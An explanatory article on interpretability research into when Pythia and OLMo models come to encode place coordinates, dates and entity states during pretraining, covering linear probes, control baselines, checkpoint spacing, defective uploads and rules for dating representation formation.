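# When Pythia and OLMo Form Representations of Space, Time and Entity State During Pretraining

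## World states, checkpoints and probes

Pythia and OLMo are two families of language models whose developers released copies of the weights from many points in training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built OLMo. The intermediate copies show the order in which a model learned things, which the finished model alone does not. Researchers use them to ask when models trained only to predict web text form each kind of information about what the text describes, such as where Lisbon is, when the Berlin Wall fell, or which box a key in a story has ended up in. They also ask how much two families, each with its own training data, can establish about language models in general.

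### Pretraining, the residual stream and checkpoints

A language model reads text as tokens, short strings from a fixed list of some 50,000 or more. Common words are single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, the loss at that position is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program averages the loss over a large batch of text and shifts every weight (the model's adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Each such update is called a step. The model is not given a table of coordinates or dates, so if its weights come to carry such facts, it is because they help predict the next token.

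Both families are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors to compute an update, which it adds back to them. A token's vector, as it is updated through the stack, is called the residual stream. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of both families during pretraining, gives its length as 768 numbers in Pythia-160M (the version with 160 million weights), 2,048 in Pythia-1B, and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the first token of a name cannot reflect the rest of the name. Researchers therefore usually take the vector at the last token.

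A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training, and researchers can load and run it like any other model. A suite is a family of models released together with its checkpoints and training data. Pythia's checkpoint names include the training step, while OLMo-2's include both the step and the tokens seen, meaning the amount of text processed up to that point. Comparisons between the suites have to use tokens because a step covers a different amount of text in each.

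### Three kinds of world state

A world state is a fact about the situation a text describes, such as the coordinates of a place (Lisbon lies near 39° north, 9° west) or the date of an event (the Berlin Wall fell in 1989). Both examples are stored knowledge, meaning that a model should be able to recall the fact from its weights when given only the name. The two kinds of fact may develop differently during training, since web text often puts a year next to an event but seldom puts a latitude next to a city.

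An entity state is the current property or location of something in a text. One example is the text "The coin is in Box 1, the key is in Box 2. Move the key from Box 2 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The right continuation names the coin and the key. A model can't recall this answer from stored knowledge, because this key exists only in these sentences, but training can give it a way to work the answer out. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) also distinguishes static background knowledge from representations of new situations. In its example, a player picks up a key from a chest, and the chest is now empty, although this is never stated.

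Entity state must also be distinguished from binding, the association of a name with its attribute before anything changes. If no operation affects Box 1, a model can answer correctly by copying the opening description, even if it cannot update a state. For that reason, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy separately for each number of operations that affect the box in question.

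Results also depend on where in the text a researcher looks. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the finished model CodeLlama-13B at the last token before its answer. When they tried to read off the location of every object across all seven boxes, accuracy on the objects mentioned in the text stayed below 30%, against a chance level of about 12%. Reading off only whether an object was in the queried box was nearly 90% accurate, against a chance level of 50%. They conclude that the model keeps no running record of the boxes' contents and gathers the relevant objects once the question is clear. A study that looked for such a record halfway through the story could therefore miss an ability that a checkpoint has.

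Li and colleagues, by contrast, recovered the final contents of a beaker from the vectors for the words that first described it. This worked because their models, BART and T5, have an encoder that processes the text in both directions. In Pythia and OLMo, the vectors for those words cannot contain information from later sentences.

### The linear probe

To test whether a world state is present in the vectors, researchers train a second, much simpler model on them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this approach and its limits. For coordinates and dates, researchers usually use the method from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which extracted a map of the world from fully trained models.

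The researcher runs n names through the model and saves the residual-stream vector at the last token of each, at one chosen layer. Stacked up, the vectors form a matrix A with n rows and as many columns as the vector has numbers. A second matrix Y holds the true answers, with two columns for latitude and longitude or one for a year. Some names stay out of the fitting. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024), which applies the recipe to 39,504 places, keeps back 20%. On the remaining names the researcher looks for the matrix W that minimises

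‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

after subtracting the averages from A and Y. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large entries in W, and the number λ sets how heavily. This is ridge regression, and it has an exact solution:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary least squares. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, that is, by how well the fit predicts each training name when that name is left out. The language model's own weights never change during any of this. Multiplying the vectors of the held-out names by W gives predictions, which R² then scores:

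R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

Here is a small case with invented numbers, for the latitudes of four held-out cities whose mean is 30.

| City | True latitude | Predicted latitude | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 25 | 400 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 100 | 400 |

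The squared errors sum to 150 and the squared distances from the mean to 1,000, so R² = 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A probe that answered 30, the mean, for every city would score 0, and a worse probe would score below 0. The typical error in the table is about 6 degrees, or nearly 700 kilometres, so a probe can have a high R² on a worldwide list of cities and still locate them only roughly.

### Guards against a misleading score

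Some of a probe's score may not come from training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, note that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity from a large enough set of random features. In their simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide gave an R² near 1 for two hidden coordinates. That figure does not transfer to language models, because the simulated inputs varied smoothly with the coordinates and the spelling of place names does not. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, obtained a rough world map from an untrained network, but they had put noisy coordinates into its inputs, so their result does not transfer either. Some names do contain clues to location, however. About a quarter of the entries in Gurnee and Tegmark's world list came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County",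 and information about the word "Iowa" can reach the probe even through random weights.

The remedy is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, as Li and colleagues did for their beakers. Their probe got every fact right for 75% of beakers with trained BART and 65% with random weights. Assuming that nothing had changed was right for 63%. Training therefore added 10 percentage points, much less than the 75% alone would suggest.

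A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answers from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it from the same vectors. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence of what the vectors encode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats this definition as standard.

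Selectivity has weaknesses that matter when comparing checkpoints. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probe moved from a trained model to a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity can change during training because control accuracy changes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table can solve the control task for any word it has seen, without learning anything.

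Random-label controls are less useful for maps than for words. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random label in training and reuse it in the test, but each place name appears in the list only once. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) shuffled the coordinates of their cities ten times and reported how much smaller the real error was than the shuffled one. After shuffling, nothing about a held-out city predicts its label, so the control R² should be near zero, or negative if the probe has overfitted. Subtracting it from the real R² therefore changes the score little, or even raises it. Tests on places and dates have to rely more on the untrained baseline and on a stricter choice of what to hold out.

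With a random split, Porto may be in the training set and Lisbon in the test set. If the model represents only that both cities are in Portugal, the probe can still learn Portugal's location from Porto and place Lisbon nearby. The resulting map looks good, although its geometry came from the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also held out whole countries and whole decades. They kept all songs, films and books by the same creator on one side of the split, because the creator's name alone indicates the approximate year.

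### Decodable and used

A world state is decodable if a probe recovers it better than a stated baseline. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the model may not use a state even if it is decodable. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the vector partway through the computation and checking whether the output changes as it should.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this for birth years in the finished model Llama-2-7B. A probe for a single number defines one direction v in the space of vectors. They took a person born in, say, the 1920s and another born in the 1980s, and replaced the first vector's component along v with the second's:

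new vector = a₁ + (v·a₂ − v·a₁)v

They then let the model complete "was born in 19". If the model uses the birth year encoded along v, its predicted decade should move towards the eighties. Intervening along the direction of an ordinary least squares probe left the squared error against the second person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Using a ridge probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained on the intervention itself reduced it to 6.4. Yet the least squares probe had predicted birth years fairly well. Its squared error on held-out people was 0.38 with birth years scaled to unit variance, or an R² of roughly 0.62, compared with 0.72 for ridge.

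The reason is how each method weights directions along which the vectors barely vary. In the coordinates that Emneby and colleagues use, a direction's weight is its covariance with the target divided by (variance + λ/n). To use invented numbers again, under least squares (λ = 0) a low-variance direction with variance 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001 gets weight 10, while a high-variance direction with variance 5 and covariance 1 gets 0.2. The probe then points almost entirely along the low-variance direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.01 and 0.196. Ridge prevents this failure but doesn't guarantee a direction that the model uses. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by its effect under intervention, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark chose theirs by prediction.

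Earlier work had found a direction that steers birth years in Llama-2-7B, so the failed intervention is evidence against the least squares probe but leaves open whether the model uses the information in some other form. Researchers can delete directions instead of swapping values. Deleting anything may do some damage, so *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) compares deleting a probe's directions with deleting the same number of random ones. For entity state, Li and colleagues spliced the encoding of an emptied beaker into the encoding of a text in which a different one was emptied. BART then produced instructions consistent with both beakers being empty 58% of the time, compared with 20% and 16% for the two original encodings.

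### From finished models to checkpoints

Researchers can fit probes to checkpoints saved during training as well as to a finished model. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, fitted probes at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B and tracked selectivity for 12 properties of words and sentences, such as part of speech. None of the 12 is a coordinate, a date or an object's location. Gurnee and Tegmark left to future work whether a model assembles separate facts, such as which country a place is in, into a geometrically coherent map at an identifiable point in training or gradually.

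A representation's formation time is the point at which it counts as present under a stated rule. A probe can show only when a state becomes decodable. Finding out when the model starts using that state would require an intervention at each checkpoint, and the two times may differ.

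## What Pythia and OLMo released, and how finely it dates an event

A study of checkpoints can date an event only to the interval between two saved copies of the weights. If coordinates are decodable at step 2,000 but not at step 1,000, they became decodable somewhere in the 1,000 updates between. How precisely a study can date the event therefore depends on which copies the developers kept and how much text the model trained on between them.

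### Pythia

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a curated collection of English-language datasets, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. The models trained on the copy have "deduped" in their names. In November 2023, EleutherAI added models of 14 and 31 million weights, trained only on the standard Pile.

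Pythia models of every size trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or 2,097,152 tokens. Training lasted 143,000 steps, for a total of 299.9 billion tokens. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the standard models did not complete a full pass through it. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion, so the models trained on it began a second pass at about step 98,700.

Within each set, all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI published the files needed to reconstruct it. A researcher can therefore count how often "Lisbon" had appeared near "Portugal" by step 4,000, for example, and the count is the same for all eight sizes. If a large model forms a representation earlier than a small one, the data can't be the reason, but the learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights, could be. Biderman and colleagues set it more than eight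 times higher for the 70M model (0.001) than for the 12B model (0.00012).

Each model has 154 checkpoints. Step 0 is the untrained model, which probing studies use as a baseline. Ten more are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) from 1,000 to 143,000. Up to step 2,000, the checkpoints date an event to within about a factor of two. After that, the fixed interval is a shrinking fraction of the training so far, so they date an event near step 100,000 to within about 1%.

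Even so, the public checkpoints just after step 1,000 are too far apart for some purposes. In a task called indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle to" with the name that appears only once. Pythia-160M does worse than chance on this task for a period early in training. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 retrained the model from scratch and saved it every 50 steps because the public checkpoints could not resolve this period. The low point came at step 2,850, or 6.0 billion tokens. There are no public checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

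### OLMo, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released three generations of OLMo. It trained the first generation on the three-trillion-token corpus documented in *Dolma* (2024). Ai2's *OLMo 7B 0424 hf* lists four first-generation models: a 1B model trained on 3 trillion tokens, a 7B model trained on 2.5 trillion, a 7B "twin" trained on 2 trillion, and a revised 7B model from April 2024 trained on 2.05 trillion. Ai2 released checkpoints of the original 7B model for every 1,000 steps, though it notes in *OLMo 7B* that it lost a few to an error. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studied how mechanisms develop during training in Pythia, but left out OLMo because checkpoints were missing at the time.

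OLMo 2 comes in sizes of 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B. Its pretraining corpus has 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95% of them from web pages (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 3.7 billion tokens, about one token in a thousand. For work on places and dates, this means that most of the training text about a city comes from ordinary web pages, and comparatively little from encyclopedia entries that state the facts directly.

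After pretraining, Ai2 switches to mid-training, a shorter stage that uses a different data mixture. The new mixture contains web text filtered more strictly, academic papers, Wikipedia, which was also used in pretraining, questions and answers, and a large amount of synthetic mathematics. The learning rate falls to zero over this stage. If a representation improves during mid-training, the cause may be the new data or the falling learning rate, and it is not possible to separate the two from the checkpoints alone.

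Mid-training also splits the single sequence of checkpoints into several runs. For the 7B model, Ai2 started three runs from the end of pretraining, trained each on 50 billion tokens in a different order, and averaged the three sets of weights. The finished OLMo-2-7B is that average, so it is not a checkpoint from any of the runs. The finished 13B model averages four runs, three of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. Ai2 also did three mid-training runs for the 1B model, but published the end of one run as the final model, according to the repository page *OLMo*. A curve that ends with the "main" release therefore follows one run to its end for the 1B model, but its last point is an average of several runs for the 7B and 13B models.

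Olmo 3, released in late 2025, has 7B and 32B models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and a third stage of 50 billion (7B) or 100 billion (32B) that teaches the models to handle long documents. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* states that the 7B model involved no averaging, so its checkpoints form one continuous run through all three stages. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of measurements of the model's internals, covers 24 of these checkpoints, spread across the three stages.

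Ai2 also released the models from three mid-training experiments that used different data mixtures. All three started from a checkpoint at 2 trillion tokens and trained for another 100 billion. A researcher could probe them for places and dates to see how much the late data affect representations that have already formed, without having to train a language model.

### From steps to tokens

To convert steps to tokens, multiply by the number of tokens in a batch, which differs by model. Walsh and colleagues report batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens for OLMo-2-7B and twice as many sequences for the 13B model. For the 1B model, the step and token counts in Ai2's checkpoint names imply about 2.10 million tokens per step, the same as for Pythia.

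| Model | Tokens per step | Tokens at step 1,000 | Last pretraining step | Tokens by then | Share of pretraining done at 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2,097,152 | 2.10 billion | 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |
| OLMo-2-1B | about 2.10 million | 2.10 billion | 1,907,359 | 4,000 billion | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,194,304 | 4.19 billion | 928,646 | 3,895 billion | 7.7% |
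| OLMo-2-13B | 8,388,608 | 8.39 billion | 596,057 | 5,000 billion | 6.0% |

The token counts in OLMo 2's checkpoint names are too rough to date early events because Ai2 evidently rounds them up to the next billion. Ai2 labels OLMo-2-7B's step 1,000 as 5 billion tokens, but the batch size gives 4.19 billion. At step 150, the label of 1 billion overstates the true figure of 0.63 billion by more than half. Olmo 3's names give the stage and the step but no token count, so anyone who needs one has to look up the batch size and calculate it.

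Two models can see the same number of tokens but get different amounts of training. After 2.1 billion tokens, Pythia has had 1,000 updates and OLMo-2-7B has had 500. OLMo 2's learning rate also rises from zero over its first 2,000 steps, so if the rise is linear, the rate at step 500 is only a quarter of its peak. An event that happens later in OLMo-2-7B than in Pythia when measured in tokens could happen at the same time when measured in updates, so a careful comparison would report both tokens and updates.

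Pythia and OLMo 2 also split text into tokens differently. Pythia's tokenizer was built on the Pile, while OLMo 2 uses a larger vocabulary that OpenAI developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a billion tokens is a somewhat different amount of text in each family. This matters little if an event occurs ten times earlier in one family than in the other, but more if the difference is 10 or 20%.

### The first few billion tokens

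Pythia's checkpoints at steps 128, 256 and 512 correspond to 0.27, 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens. Counting from step 1, nine checkpoints fall within the first billion tokens, so a researcher can follow a representation that forms during that period.

OLMo 2 offers much less. According to its code page, checkpoints are available "at minimum every 1000 training steps", but the public files do not match this. In the Hugging Face discussion *Stage clarifications*, the user Neelectric listed the irregular checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B (steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 2,150) and found seven later ones apparently missing, including step 100,000. An Ai2 employee replied that no strict rule required 1,000-step intervals.

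Step 150, at 0.63 billion tokens, is the only one of these checkpoints within the first billion. The next, step 600, is at 2.5 billion. If a representation formed at 0.4 billion tokens in both families, Pythia's checkpoints would place the event between 0.27 and 0.54 billion. In OLMo-2-7B, the representation would already be present at step 150, with no earlier trained checkpoint to show how it formed. An untrained copy at step 0 would at least provide a baseline. It is unclear from Neelectric's list whether one is public, because step 0 fits the 1,000-step pattern and would not count as irregular.

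The official OLMo-2-1B release includes step 0, but its next checkpoint on the 1,000-step grid is step 10,000, at 21 billion tokens. Every change seen in Pythia's first 10,000 steps would fall within that one interval. Ai2 later filled part of the gap with a separate release, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. It retrained the model from the official step 0 and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000, or 78 billion tokens. The first checkpoint after step 0 is still at 2.1 billion tokens, twice as many as Pythia had seen by step 512. Another rerun covers OLMo-2-1B's first 1,000 steps.

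Ai2 warns that its new checkpoints are not identical to the original run, because training on large clusters is not deterministic. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an attempt to repeat Pythia's training and shows how large this effect can be. The experimenter restarted Pythia-70M-deduped from its published step 0 with the same data but fewer processors, which changes the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers. The cosine similarity between the two runs' full sets of weights, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, was 0.9999 at step 128, 0.990 at step 512 and 0.933 at step 1,000. Two such runs may well form a map of the world at the same point, but sharing starting weights and data doesn't guarantee it. Ai2's early-training release can be compared directly with the original run, because the repositories for both have checkpoints at steps 10,000,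 20,000 and 30,000.

If the 13B model were saved every 1,000 steps, its first trained checkpoint would come at 8.4 billion tokens. Pythia has saved 14 trained checkpoints by that point.

### After 300 billion tokens

OLMo-2-7B is more useful for studying late training. Pythia's last checkpoint matches it in token count at step 71,500, when OLMo-2-7B still has 92% of its pretraining left. A model may need a trillion tokens to learn a fact that appears rarely on the web, and Pythia's training is too short to show that happening. If a probe fails on the finished Pythia-6.9B and succeeds on the finished OLMo-2-7B, the extra text may explain the difference, as may the different corpus and architecture. To compare the two models at about the same number of tokens, a researcher can probe OLMo-2-7B's checkpoints near step 71,500.

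That comparison is still between a model that has finished training and one that has not. Pythia's learning rate has fallen to its final low value by 300 billion tokens. OLMo-2-7B follows a schedule designed for 5 trillion tokens, and by Walsh and colleagues' figures, its learning rate at 300 billion is still about 99% of its peak. Weights tend to settle as the learning rate falls, so some of the difference between the two probes could come from the different schedules.

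### Missing and duplicate checkpoints

Both suites have had faulty uploads. A Hugging Face thread, *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, lists missing checkpoints of Pythia-12B, and an EleutherAI researcher replied that she had uploaded them. EleutherAI replaced all the Pythia models in April 2023. The older versions remain online with "v0" in their names, and three of the older sizes were trained with batches of 4 million tokens. According to the copy of the documentation at Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI relabelled the checkpoints of those three sizes to match the other models' token counts, so "step1000" of the old Pythia-1.4B is actually step 500.

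EleutherAI trained every Pythia model except the 1B in fp16, a 16-bit number format. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a known problem with fp16 in Pythia and avoids it by running all its models in 32-bit precision.

Pythia-2.8B has the most serious defect. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* compares five generations of uploads and finds that the current standard model is corrupt in two ways, depending on the file format. In two formats, every checkpoint holds the same weights, which are nearly identical to those of the finished deduped model. In a third, which splits the weights across several files, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduped model at the same step.

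Neither fault produces an error message. With the first, a probe would detect a finished model's knowledge at the earliest checkpoint, and the curve would stay flat after that. The second is harder to notice because the curve looks normal. A researcher who compared the standard and deduped models as separate runs would see perfect agreement and might mistake it for a successful replication.

The weights of pythia-2.8b-deduped are intact, but the model is probably mislabeled and was trained on the standard Pile. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model's predictions reflect the order in which a particular training run read its text. For this model, the order of the standard Pile gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, while the order of the deduplicated Pile gave 0.91, which is no evidence of a match. The attempted reproduction also trained from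 the published step 0 on each dataset. In the closest match to the original set-up, the standard Pile produced weights slightly closer to the published ones (a distance of 2.36, against 2.63 for the deduplicated Pile). For the 70M model, whose label nobody doubts, the deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected. The write-up calls this "convincing but not conclusive". If it is right, the two current 2.8B models offer at most one training run between them, on the standard Pile.

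The v0 uploads of the 2.8B model show no such faults, but they cannot replace the current ones for studying early events because they lack checkpoints at step 0 and at power-of-two steps, which EleutherAI added only in the April 2023 versions. According to a postscript to the reproduction attempt, EleutherAI is now fixing the corrupt files.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) had already left out the 2.8B model after finding a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the data order. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) also excludes it, because of duplicate weights, and at the other sizes counts only checkpoints whose weights differ. Without the 2.8B model, the Pythia series jumps from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, so a study that finds a representation in the larger model but not the smaller cannot determine the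 size between them at which it first appears.

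## How a formation date is read off a training curve

Fitting a probe at every checkpoint gives a curve of scores, and the researcher needs a rule for picking the formation date from it. The choice of rule can matter far more than the spacing of the checkpoints, because two reasonable rules applied to the same scores can give dates that differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Four dates from one set of checkpoints

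The onset is the first checkpoint at which the score passes a stated threshold and stays above it for a stated number of checkpoints. The steepest rise is the interval between neighbouring checkpoints in which the score climbs fastest. The plateau starts at the first checkpoint from which the score stays close to its final value. First use in behaviour is the first checkpoint at which the model's own answers are reliably better than chance, and it is read from a second curve that scores those answers instead of a probe's. Such answers show that the model uses the information in some form, though not necessarily along the probe's direction.

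The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a latitude probe on a Pythia model and how often the model correctly answers which of two cities is further north. Guessing would give 50%.

| Step | Probe R² for latitude | City pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 64 | 0.03 | 50% |
| 128 | 0.09 | 49% |
| 256 | 0.11 | 51% |
| 512 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.28 | 51% |
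| 4,000 | 0.47 | 52% |
| 8,000 | 0.58 | 54% |
| 16,000 | 0.64 | 61% |
| 32,000 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 64,000 | 0.70 | 74% |
| 143,000 | 0.71 | 76% |

Four plausible rules give these dates:

| Date | Rule | Step | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | R² at least 0.05 above step 0, three checkpoints in a row | 128 | 0.27 billion |
| Steepest rise | Largest gain per unit of log step | about 2,830 | 5.9 billion |
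| First use in behaviour | At least 55% correct, three checkpoints in a row | 16,000 | 34 billion |
| Plateau | R² at least 95% of its final value from then on | 64,000 | 134 billion |

The plateau's step number is 500 times the onset's. At the onset, R² is only 0.09, so the probe does little better than placing every city at the average latitude. The claim that "the model represents latitude by step 128" would be true under the onset rule but mislead most readers.

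The date also depends on details within each rule. Defining the start of the plateau as 90% of the final score instead of 95% moves it from step 64,000 to step 16,000, because the curve is nearly flat there. The location of the steepest rise depends on whether the horizontal axis is logarithmic or linear. On a log axis, where each doubling of training counts equally, the score rises fastest between steps 2,000 and 4,000. On a linear axis, it rises fastest between steps 64 and 128, gaining 0.06 in 64 updates.

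### Onsets of 35 word categories

*Learning to Read Out* uses an onset rule for categories from WordNet, a lexical database that sorts words into broad groups such as nouns for animals. Its probes for these categories take their inputs from the readout rather than the residual stream. The readout is the matrix that turns a token's final vector into a score for every possible next token, and it has one row per token in the vocabulary. Each probe separates the rows of one category's tokens from all the others. It is trained on two-thirds of the rows and scored on the rest by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on category members and its accuracy on other tokens. Guessing gives 0.5, however small the category is.

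A category's onset is the first checkpoint at which balanced accuracy is at least

max(0.55, acc₀ + 0.05)

at that checkpoint and the next two, where acc₀ is the accuracy at step 0. If the untrained model gives 0.48, the threshold is 0.55. If it gives 0.53, the threshold is 0.58. The second term stops a category from counting as learned merely because random weights already separate it a little.

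The study applied this rule at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, to the 35 categories with at least 20 suitable whole-word tokens. All the onsets fall between steps 128 and 1,000, with 19 at step 256, or 0.54 billion tokens. Median accuracy rises from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. For 33 of the categories, the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints also falls between steps 128 and 1,000, so the onset and the steepest rise are close together, unlike in the invented curve. In Pythia-1B, the median onset is at step 512 and the latest is at step 2,000.

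At step 256, some categories may be decodable because their words are similarly common or similarly long. The onset rule cannot rule this out because it compares each score only with the score at step 0. A control probe in the study uses only superficial facts about each token, such as its length, its frequency and whether it starts with a capital, and it predicts some categories well. Median accuracy on the real rows exceeds that control from step 512 onward.

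The other check is whether the test set repeats words from the training set. "dog" and "Dog" are separate tokens, and 37% of the category members in the study's test set had a variant of the same word in the training set. When the study put all variants of a word in the same set, the early rise did not change, but the final median fell to 0.841. One category, nouns for relations, stayed at 0.5 throughout, so its apparent onset had come entirely from repeated words. Neighbouring cities split between the two sets could similarly give a map probe a false onset.

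### The steepest rise and Concept Energy

Wang and colleagues date decodability by the steepest rise. For a score M at checkpoints t₁, t₂ and so on, they find the interval with the largest value of

(M(tᵢ₊₁) − M(tᵢ)) / (log tᵢ₊₁ − log tᵢ)

and take the interval's midpoint on a log scale, √(tᵢ × tᵢ₊₁), as the date. If two intervals tie, the earlier one counts, and a score that never rises has no date. M is selectivity, the real score minus the control score. Their 19 checkpoints run from step 1 to step 143,000 and roughly double each time.

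Each layer has its own curve and date, so Wang and colleagues average the logarithms of the dates across layers. The average can fall at a time when hardly any layer is changing. For the frequency of single tokens in Pythia-1B, the reported date falls between two groups of layers. Of the 14 curves with usable dates, five rise fastest between steps 32 and 64, and eight between steps 512 and 1,000.

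The steepest rise shows when a probe's score improved. It does not show whether the next-token loss was most sensitive to that information at the time. Wang and colleagues measure this with Concept Energy. At a sample of token positions, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the residual-stream vector, which is the direction in which a small change to the vector would raise the loss fastest. A probe also picks out directions in the same space: one if it predicts a single number, and C − 1 if it sorts inputs into C classes. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's directions. The share of the squared gradient that lies in the probe's subspace is

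π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

with both sums over the sampled positions. In a space of d dimensions, a random subspace with k directions would contain k/d of it on average. The comparison with that baseline is called Optimization Engagement:

OE = log₂(π / (k/d))

A value of 0 means that the probe's directions contain no more of the gradient than random ones would, and each additional unit means twice as much. To discount directions that merely identify individual words, Wang and colleagues subtract the OE of a control probe fitted to random labels:

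Concept Energy = OE(real task) − OE(control task)

The part-of-speech probe has 16 classes and therefore 15 directions. Pythia-1B's vectors have 2,048 numbers, so a random subspace of 15 directions would contain 0.73% of the squared gradient. As a hypothetical example, if the real probe's subspace contained 2.9% and the control's 1.5%, the two OE values would be about 2 and 1, and the Concept Energy would be 1. Measured values are usually smaller. In Pythia-410M, the median Concept Energy for parts of speech from step 64 onward was 0.38, which means the real probe's share was about 1.3 times the control's after each was divided by its random baseline.

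The 12 tasks cover token statistics, grammar and word meaning. In Pythia-1B, 59% of Concept Energy measurements were positive during the first 32 steps, and 90% were positive from step 64 onward. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity in 11 tasks in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-410M, the two events coincided for the remaining task, parts of speech. In Pythia-1B, the peak came slightly after the rise for parts of speech, and the events coincided for two other grammatical tasks. Wang and colleagues count two events as coinciding if they are less than a factor of √2 apart.

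Whether the loss acts on a concept before the concept becomes decodable depends on how Concept Energy is dated. About 45% of the layer curves have more than one peak, and choosing the earliest favours an early date for Concept Energy. Concept Energy comes before decodability in 8 tasks in Pythia-410M and 7 in Pythia-1B when it is dated by the highest point of the curve, but in only 4 tasks in each model when it is dated by the step by which half of its positive total has accumulated. Wang and colleagues also warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that the model uses a concept.

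### Place words and places

Neither Wang and colleagues' 12 tasks nor the 35 WordNet categories include coordinates, dates or object states. The closest labels in either set are for kinds of word. Wang and colleagues' named-entity task sorts names into people, organisations and locations, and their noun task has a class for locations. *Learning to Read Out* includes WordNet's noun categories for locations and times because both had enough tokens. A perfect score on any of these would show that the vectors mark "Lisbon" as a place, for example, but not that they encode where Lisbon is.

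The two kinds of information probably also develop at different speeds. A model can learn that a word names a place from patterns that thousands of place names share, such as following "in" or "near". To learn a place's coordinates, it needs information specific to that place, and it may see a small town's name only a few times in billions of tokens. The WordNet probes also use only single-token words, which tend to be common, whereas lists of places contain many rare names that span several tokens.

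These dates do not set an earliest possible date for a map either. A coordinate probe could pass its threshold as soon as the vectors reflect anything that names from one region share, such as a language, and this could happen before the model reliably treats the names as places.

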